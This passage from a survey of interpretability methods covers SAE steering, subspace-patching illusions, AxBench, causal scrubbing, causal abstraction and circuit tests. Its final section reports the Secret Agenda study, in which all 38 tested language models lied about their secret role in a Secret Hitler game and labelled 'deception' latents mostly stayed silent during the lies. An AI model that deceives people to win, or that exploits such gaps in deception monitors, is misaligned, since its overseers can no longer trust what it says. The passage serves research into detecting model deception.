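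This steering result is much weaker evidence about how the unedited model works. The latent did not come near the steered value on the text used to find its maximum, and later layers may respond to such an extreme value in ways they never respond to an ordinary one. The model also doesn't normally claim to be the bridge when it reads a passage about it, even though such a passage activates the latent.

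The experiment also does not show that the model needs this latent to discuss the bridge, since it may be able to produce the same output without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the related point that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account of its role in the model's computation is wrong.

### A patch that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the clearest example of an edit that succeeds without revealing how a model works. Their paper concerns subspace patching, a version of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation lying along a chosen direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1 and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}$ is the activation from the other run, the patch is

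$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \left(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}\right)\mathbf{v}$$

This can change the output only if the two runs differ along $\mathbf{v}$ and later layers respond to changes along $\mathbf{v}$. But $\mathbf{v}$ can meet both conditions without carrying the information from one part of the model to the next, because one component of $\mathbf{v}$ can meet the first condition while a different component meets the second.

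A network with three hidden units shows how. It takes a number *x* and returns the same number:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit tracks the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second can affect the output but is zero on every input, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the network is running on *x* = 1 and a researcher patches in some of its activations from a run on *x* = 5.

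| Part copied from the other run | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Along the diagonal direction in the last row, the two runs have the values $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, along that direction, which raises each of the first two units by 2. Only the change in unit 2 affects the output, raising it by 4. The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, although unit 3, which normally determines the output, still has the value 1. Unit 2 has the value 2, which no real input can give it.

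Steering can go wrong even more easily, because it doesn't require activation along the direction to vary between inputs. Adding 2 to unit 2 raises this network's output by 4, even though that unit carries no information. SAE decoder vectors are probably less likely to be purely dormant, since the SAE learns them by reconstructing activations that occur in the network, but they could still have a dormant component.

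### The same effect in GPT-2

Real models can contain many such directions. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues used the task in which GPT-2 predicts that John gave the drink to Mary. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The researchers looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it makes the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They applied DAS to the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found contributes little to the task, and to the residual stream just after that layer.

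The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100% the difference is zero, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Part copied | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
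| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, the trained direction removed nearly half of the preference, but copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect, as it would in the three-unit network. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer learned.

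The direction in the residual stream looks much more trustworthy. Removing the part that the name movers do not read made little difference, and the direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the one that most affected those heads' attention. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The residual stream is also a safer place to look because every earlier contribution at that token must pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

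Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made a model give the wrong location for a landmark. This may explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by editing an MLP layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks really distribute information, and that a good method ought to find them.

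The main technical argument from Wu, Geiger and colleagues is that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that everyone considers genuine. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is the genuine route, but its direction (0, 0, 1) overlaps with combinations of units 2 and 3 that cancel in the output. Removing that overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this shortened vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the genuine direction appears to lose 80% of its effect.

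Their calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling the vector to length 1, which gives an output of 5, the same output as for the misleading diagonal direction. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's criticism. But the network is a special case because it has only one output. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units would make the misleading direction the genuine one.

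In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a drop of about 50% in the logit difference could lower a probability only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true in general but less persuasive here, because GPT-2 starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction would lower odds like these to about 6.5 to 1, which is a large change for one component even if it seldom flips the answer.

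Their objection to the factual experiment is stronger. DAS trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned a way to produce one particular answer rather than a general representation of location.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. A dormant route is a discovery about what a network could be made to compute, but the −8% is the most useful result for finding out how the model normally reaches its answer. It shows that changing the whole MLP activation to its value on the other sentence did not move the answer towards the other name. The layer could contain two real signals that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many MLP layers would.

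### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and $\mathbf{w}$ the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. To a first approximation, patching along a unit direction $\mathbf{d}$ has the effect

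$$e(\mathbf{d}) \approx (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta})$$

The effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 4 and patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4. Patching along both is the same as copying units 1 and 2, and leaves the output unchanged.

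DAS usually trains its direction with an objective that rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions that have a larger effect than replacing the entire input. On one movie-review task, a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer three times as much as replacing the input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, with everything else unchanged, removed most of the excess. A large effect from a trained direction may therefore come partly from the training method.

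By this standard, the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is only slightly inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. The MLP direction has no natural effect to match.

### Good detectors can be poor at steering

The patching results show that an effective edit need not use the model's normal route. *AxBench* shows that a direction that detects a concept well may not produce an effective edit. It covers 500 concepts at two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

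| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents by how well they separated labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

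One likely reason is that detecting a concept and reproducing it require different directions. Suppose a concept of strength *a* moves the activation along (1, 0), while unrelated variation of strength *n* moves it along (1, 1). The activation is then $(a+n,\ n)$. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers *a* by subtracting the unrelated part. But adding (1, −1) to steer the model would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. A difference of means would give (1, 0), the right direction to add, if the unrelated variation was the same on average in both groups. For the same reason, researchers steer with a latent's decoder vector and not its encoder vector.

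Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split among decoder vectors. They multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits, to list the tokens that the latent would promote if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the fraction of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list. The output score measures how much a token from the list gains in probability and rank when the latent is amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

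In Gemma 2, a layer 8 latent that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent that promoted "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair. Across thousands of randomly chosen latents, few scored highly on both measures. Latents with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and latents with high output scores were mostly in late layers.

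A label based on a latent's effects can therefore be a poor guide to when the latent fires. Naming the layer 22 latent "hair" because of what it makes the model write gives no reason to expect it to fire on every mention of hair. If it doesn't fire on such text, that is little evidence that the concept is absent.

Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better on *AxBench*. Part of that gain comes from other differences in their set-up. In Gemma 2 9B, applying the strictest filter to their latents raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

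### Does a better label mean better steering?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) compared interpretability and steering scores across 90 SAEs trained on three models. The interpretability score measures how well a latent's label predicts which texts activate it. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, meaning they put a random pair of SAEs in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. The correlation fell to about zero when the comparison included only latents that strongly changed the model's next-token probabilities.

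These are averages for whole SAEs, so they do not show how well an individual latent's label predicts its effect. They do indicate that a high interpretability score is a poor substitute for testing the effect directly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly concludes that correlation with the target behaviour is not a good enough basis on its own for choosing latents.

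Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more favourable to SAEs. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On several of these sites, steering with the matched latents did about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, though still worse than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Some of the poor results in *AxBench* may therefore be due to bad labels, as *AxBench* itself suggested.

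However, the matching procedure strongly favours precision over recall. It scores each latent as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag, so false positives lower the score sharply. A latent that detects 10% of relevant posts with no false positives would score 0.18, while one that detects 90% with a false positive rate of 1% would score 0.15. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen found to steer well could therefore be inactive on most posts about their topic.

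### Controls for a steering experiment

Steering, like ablation, needs controls of the same size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses 50 random directions at its main steering strength, along with an unrelated SAE latent. The unrelated latent is the stricter control, because a random direction overlaps only slightly with the directions that later layers read and so may do little even when many meaningful directions would produce the same effect as the feature. If a feature has many close neighbours, it would be sensible to test the closest ones too.

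An edit of fixed size can also disturb the activations much more at some tokens than at others. In one model in that paper, the activation vectors had an average length of 1,577 in the prompt but only about 840 in the model's response. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 lengthens a vector of average length by about 18% in the prompt and about 56% in the response. Matching the size of a control edit is therefore useful only if the control is applied at the same positions.

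Researchers should also steer at values that the latent reaches on real text. If clamping a latent to a typical value shifts the output towards the concept, later layers probably respond to its ordinary activity. An effect that appears only at ten times the latent's normal maximum is much weaker evidence. Even a normal value can be unusual in its context, so it helps to also copy in the whole activation from a matched text that contains the concept and compare the two effects.

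Researchers should measure the side effects of steering separately. In *AxBench*, a steering method could make the model mention the concept in every response and still score badly because the responses ignored the instructions. If steering with a "deception" latent makes a model give false answers, the researcher should check whether the model has also become worse at arithmetic or reading comprehension, because the false answers could be mistakes.

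Finally, the latent should be compared with a difference of means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This method needs labelled examples but no SAE, and it outperformed SAE latents in *AxBench*. In a test of steering the language in which a model replies, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a difference of means on the original activations and 42.3 for one based on SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

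This comparison is especially useful when steering with a latent fails, as it has for some deception features. If steering with the difference of means works at the same layer, the model responds to a direction associated with the concept, and the problem is the latent or its label. If both fail, the concept may still affect the model's behaviour at another layer, or in a form that adding a single direction cannot reproduce.

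## Causal scrubbing and other swap tests of a whole explanation

Ablation and steering each change one feature and measure the effect. Neither tests whether all the inputs on which a feature is inactive are equivalent for the model's behaviour. A researcher can test this by swapping activations between those inputs. If the inputs are equivalent, the model's answers should stay the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, turned this idea into a general test of explanations.

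### The algorithm

An explanation needs three parts before anyone can scrub it:

- a graph of the model's computation, in which each node is an activation and arrows show which activations feed into which;
- a smaller graph of the proposed explanation, in which each node has a value that people can understand, such as whether a feature fires;
- a mapping from each node of the explanation to a node of the model.

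The mapping identifies where the model represents a value, but not how to read it from the activation. It implies only that if two inputs have the same value in the explanation, their activations at that node are interchangeable. Activations outside the mapping should not matter, so they should be interchangeable between any two inputs.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all at once:

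1. Pick a random reference input and start at the model's output.
2. For each activation that feeds into the current node and is part of the explanation, pick a random input with the same value in the explanation. Compute the activation for that input, repeating steps 2 and 3 for everything that feeds into it.
3. For activations that the explanation leaves out, use their values on a random input.
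4. Compute the model's output from this mixture and score it against the right answer for the reference input.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the scores.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that takes three numbers and checks whether the first or second is above 3. The proposed explanation is that activation A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, D combines them, and C is irrelevant. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). For D, the algorithm might pick (8, 0, 4), for which the answer is also yes. To match that input, it then takes A from an input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B from one whose second number is not, such as (1, 2, 9). C can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the model will still output yes.

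The usual score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Each *L* is an average loss, and the baseline is the loss after the researcher destroys the information that the explanation is about. The share is 100% if the swaps leave the loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it to the baseline. It can fall outside this range. Resample ablation is the special case in which the researcher swaps only the one component that the explanation leaves out.

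### Why swapping can test silence

Suppose a model classifies texts by whether they contain some concept, and it is correct on all 100 test inputs. The concept is present in 40 of them. A feature fires on 30 of those 40 and on no other inputs, so it has 100% precision and 75% recall. A researcher proposes that whether this feature fires determines the model's answer, and maps "fires or silent" to the whole activation vector at the feature's layer.

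If this explanation is right, the 30 inputs that activate the feature are interchangeable with each other, and so are the 70 that don't. Causal scrubbing replaces each input's activation vector with one drawn at random from the same group.

| Feature | Concept | Inputs | Chance that the new vector reverses the answer | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Present | 30 | 0 | 0 |
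| Silent | Present | 10 | 60/70 | 8.6 |
| Silent | Absent | 60 | 10/70 | 8.6 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to about 83%, because the silent group contains inputs that the model treats differently. Setting the feature to zero would have affected only the 30 inputs on which it fires.

In general, a group with *m* inputs that contain the concept and *n* that do not will produce 2*mn*/(*m* + *n*) wrong answers on average. The same formula applies to the group on which the latent fires, so false positives also lower the score. The test can measure how much a change improves the explanation. If a second latent fires on eight of the ten missed cases and a researcher adds it to the explanation, only two missed cases remain among the 62 inputs on which both latents are silent. Scrubbing would then cause about 3.9 errors, for an accuracy of 96%.

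These figures are valid only if the concept affects the output solely through the swapped activations. Copying only the feature's own value between two inputs where it is silent would replace zero with zero, so the researcher has to swap the whole vector. If the concept could also reach the output by another route, such as through a different token, the model might still answer correctly after the swap, and the researcher would underestimate how much the feature misses. The full algorithm prevents this by replacing the activations on every route outside the explanation with activations from random inputs.

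Swapping the whole vector also changes everything else it represents. This is harmless when the output is a yes-or-no answer that depends only on the concept. If the model is writing an essay, the swap may change the topic and the characters' names, so performance would collapse even if the feature always detected its concept. The test therefore needs a narrow behaviour, or swaps between inputs that match in every other relevant way.

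Unlike measuring recall, a swap test does not require anyone to label the concept in advance. The researcher needs to know only which inputs the feature fires on and how the model answers. If swapping two inputs on which the feature does not fire reverses an answer, those inputs differ in some way that the feature does not capture, and a person can read them to find out how.

### Balanced brackets

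Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on a three-layer transformer trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In the proposed explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. A third checks that the nesting depth, read from right to left, never becomes negative.

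In an early version of the explanation, the first two heads checked only for equal numbers, and scrubbing kept 88% of the performance. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised this to 93%. The researchers then specified how the heads obtained their information, which allowed many more swaps. The score was 88% with details for the first two heads, 84% with details for the third, and 72% with both. They concluded that the explanation was reasonably but not completely accurate.

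The 72% looks less impressive because a constant guess would score higher. The model's average loss was 0.0003, the loss under the full explanation was 1.22, and the baseline loss, which came from shuffling the right answers, was 4.30. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced would give a loss of 0.57. By the same formula, this guess would keep 87% of the performance.

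The scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was still worse than that of a constant guess, because it was often very confident when it was wrong.

### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a small language model with two attention layers. An induction head helps a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the current text ends in "Durs", the head attends to what followed the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability of "ley".

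An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and compares them to determine which tokens to attend to. It then copies information, called the value, from those tokens. On the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens, while its keys come from a head in the previous layer that records which token came before each one.

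The researchers tested these three claims separately and together, then refined the explanation in four steps. Each figure in the table is the share of performance kept.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with average attention patterns | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
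| Leaves several first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces some of those heads with a simpler description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account was therefore badly incomplete for this model, even though two of its three claims scored well separately. In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the other three, so an explanation can be poor even when the error in each claim seems tolerable.

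The fourth row has the highest score, but the researchers preferred the last explanation because it was more specific about what the heads do. The percentages are also on a different scale from those for the bracket model, because the baseline here came from replacing only the induction heads' outputs. That replacement raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so 35% means 35% of that small increase.

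### How a wrong explanation can pass

Errors can cancel if the metric is an average. In the example with 100 inputs, about 8.6 answers change from yes to no and about as many change from no to yes. If the behaviour to be explained were how often the model answers yes, the rate would stay at 40% and the explanation would appear perfect.

In the bracket experiment, one version of the explanation described the third head's input at each position in the string and kept 77% of the performance. The researchers then made it more specific by splitting this input into parts that could each come from a different string. This stricter test should have been harder to pass, but the score rose to 84%. Evidence that a string was unbalanced had leaked into the scrubbed activations, and mixing parts from several strings diluted it. The researchers did not accept the improvement as genuine.

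A false explanation can even make the model look better than it is. In an artificial game, also from the causal scrubbing work, a model is asked to guess a bit that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also decline to answer and score nothing. Its best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average.

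Suppose someone proposes that the model guesses in easy rounds but gives the right answer in hard ones. Scrubbing replaces half the hard inputs with easy inputs on which the model happened to guess the required bit. The model then appears to compute the right answer for half the hard inputs, and its average score rises to about 2.6.

Several explanations can also pass the same test. If two features fire on exactly the same inputs in the dataset, causal scrubbing cannot show which one the model uses. An explanation on which every detail of the input matters permits no swaps and always keeps 100% of the performance, so a score means little unless we also know how many swaps the explanation allowed.

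The result also depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose a model detects a concept perfectly, and a researcher tests the explanation that it relies on the invented feature with a recall of 28.5%. On ordinary text, where 1% of passages contain the concept, scrubbing leaves the model 98.6% accurate. A dead latent would give almost the same result, 98.0%, because most swaps are between two passages that both lack the concept. On a dataset where half the passages contain the concept, the same test leaves the model only 58% accurate. To test whether the feature's silence shows that the concept is absent, the dataset therefore needs many passages that contain the concept, including the kinds that the feature might miss.

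Causal scrubbing is also awkward to use with continuous quantities, because it swaps activations only between inputs with exactly the same value in the explanation. If no other input in the dataset has the required value, no swap is possible.

Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If adding a detail changes the score a lot, the original explanation left out something important. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the adversary thinking of the right details.

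The researchers later became less sure what the scores mean. One of them wrote in a comment on the original article that a score of 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation, but that the much lower scores they obtained were hard to interpret. The same researcher proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs on which the model fails. Buck Shlegeris, another of the researchers, commented that the main contribution was negative results, and that these led the group to abandon interpretability work a few months later.

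### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the model's behaviour. A related method also makes swaps that should change it, and checks for the predicted change. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and colleagues used an early version of the related method in 2020 to study how transformers handle negation and related word meanings. They later developed its theory from Beckers and Halpern's work on causal abstraction, which holds when one causal model is an accurate simplification of another.

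One of their tasks asks whether two pairs of objects agree, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. A plausible algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the results. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher chooses an activation that might represent "the left pair matches" and performs an interchange intervention:

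1. Run the network on a base input in which both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. Replace the chosen activation with its value on a source input in which the left pair does not match.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, which now has "no" for the left pair and "yes" for the right, and so answers no.
4. Check whether the network also answers no.

The proportion of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

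In the example with 100 inputs, the algorithm answers yes if the feature fires and no if it is silent. After a swap, the network's answer depends on whether the source contains the concept, while the algorithm's depends on whether the feature fires on the source. The two disagree when the source is one of the ten missed cases, so the accuracy is 90% if the researcher picks sources at random. Comparing the feature with the network's ordinary answers would also give 90%. The swap adds evidence that this activation controls the answer but does not reveal more misses.

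Few concepts correspond to individual neurons, so researchers usually learn a mapping that locates the relevant part of the activation. Distributed alignment search learns a linear mapping. Makelov and colleagues used it to find misleading directions in GPT-2, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to find variables in Llama that take part in reasoning about cyclic concepts.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit almost any network can pass as an implementation of almost any algorithm for its task. Their theorem assumes that

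- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs;
- some activation at each layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons to match the structure of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, a mapping with no limits can identify the input that produced an activation, run the algorithm itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

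Such mappings can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear ones on the task with two pairs and reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights. They also tested language models on the task of predicting that John gives the drink to Mary. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable recording the order of the names. With a nonlinear mapping, even language models with random weights reached 100%. Two small trained models that had never learned the task also aligned well with the algorithm. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

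All types of mapping failed for an algorithm that copied the first object and then computed the answer in one step, with accuracy staying around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear mapping was too small for this case. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited dataset or that it will work on new inputs.

The result undermines interchange tests with very flexible mappings, but it leaves those with linear mappings mostly unaffected. Restricting the mapping to linear functions assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. The assumption is therefore reasonable for now. As with nonlinear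 probes, a useful control is to train the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the network.

### Faithful and complete circuits

Many explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of the model's components that supposedly carries out a task. Wang and colleagues, who found the 26-head circuit for the task with Mary and John, proposed separate criteria for whether a circuit works and whether it leaves anything out. Let *F(M)* be the full model's performance and *F(C)* the circuit's performance when everything else is ablated. The circuit is faithful if the difference between them is small:

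$$\left|F(M) - F(C)\right| \approx 0$$

It is complete if this remains true after removing any set of components *K* in the circuit from both:

$$\left|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)\right| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

Suppose a model detects lies using two latents, either of which is enough. A circuit that includes only one of them is faithful, because it gives the same answers as the model. But if a researcher removes that latent from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

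A circuit can satisfy both criteria and still wrongly imply that a concept is absent whenever its main feature is inactive. If the test set contains only lies on which a "deception" latent fires, a separate latent that handles lies about medical records may never activate. Removing components will then not reveal that the circuit lacks this second latent. Tests of both criteria therefore need to include inputs on which the main feature is inactive but the model's behaviour shows that it has detected the concept.

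Completeness is also hard to check exhaustively, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. If a researcher tests 100 randomly chosen subsets and finds no large gap, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all subsets have one. A random sample could therefore easily miss a gap as large as the one Wang and colleagues found by searching for the worst subsets.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns criteria of this kind into formal statistical tests. One test checks for minimality, meaning that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. A published circuit for completing Python docstrings passed this test. But removing 20% of the connections from each of two other circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model. A circuit can contain connections like these and still leave out parts that matter.

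### Heads that failed to transfer a computation

A strong test of what a component represents is to copy its activation into a different prompt and see whether the model then performs the original prompt's computation. If a head represents "add these times", copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this with attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. The heads went through four tests:

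1. *Necessity*: removing the head harms one type of task more than the others.
2. *Decodability*: a linear classifier can read information about the task from the head's activation.
3. *Repair*: after the head has been ablated, restoring its original activation on the same prompt undoes most of the damage.
4. *Transfer*: copying its activation to a matched prompt changes the answer to fit the source prompt's operation.

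In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about times by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The drop on other tasks was at most 0.486. For the leading head, restoring the activation on the prompt reversed 82% of the drop.

Copying this head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding score rose by 1.338. Answers that merely had the right format also became more likely. The activation evidently carried general information about the prompt, and there was no sign that it carried information specific to addition.

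Quirke presents eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests through their effect on the prompt, but all eight failed the transfer test. In some cases the patch had almost no effect, and in others the control had about as large an effect as the patch. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task.

Despite these failures, the models may still have a movable representation of these operations. The target prompt still specifies subtraction, so other heads can keep carrying that information after the patch. The representation could also be spread across several heads or lie in the MLP layers.

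The outcome also depends on whether the transfer method can detect such a representation when one exists. In Qwen, adding a direction already known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, only one of three training runs produced a strong, compact representation of the operation. Changing that representation switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. Quirke has no comparable success for the attention heads in the large models, so we don't know how often the test would detect a representation in them.

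## Safety monitoring and what silent features have meant in practice

Swap tests need a behaviour that a researcher can run hundreds of times and score. Someone who monitors a deployed model may have only one conversation and a list of the features that fired during it. Researchers have used conversations in which models lied to test whether the absence of a feature labelled "deception" from such a list shows that the model was honest. They have also compared labelled features with probes trained for the same task.

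### Lying in the Secret Agenda game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted the party game Secret Hitler to make language models lie. The prompt assigns the model the role of Fascist Leader, tells it to play "ruthlessly to win" and includes an invented record of the first five rounds. The leader wins immediately if the other players elect it president. In round six, two players demand to know whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, so a false answer is the easiest way to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

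The researchers then looked at labelled latents from public SAEs for Google's Gemma models.

| Latent | Automatic label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly silent |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

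They also tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B, in a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". When they set a feature to its minimum or maximum, the model usually either kept lying about its side or became incoherent. Suppressing a feature for bananas, by contrast, did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Steering changed whether the model lied in only a few cases. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text, and raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to its maximum made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

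This work is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. The small samples limit its estimates of how often each model lies, but they matter less for the latents, since one clear lie on which a latent is silent shows that it can miss lies. A bigger problem is that the paper does not count the lies on which each latent was silent, so readers cannot calculate its recall. An appendix describes latents 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which is hard to reconcile with the main text unless it refers to the keyword search that found them. The paper also lacks a comparison with honest players. Every version of the game involves secret roles, so latent 5665 might fire just as reliably when the model tells the truth.

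The failed steering is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppressing a silent feature, like ablating one, changes nothing, so we would expect this result if the deception features were silent in Llama too. Amplifying them could not reveal much either, because the model was already lying.

### Talking about deception and deceiving

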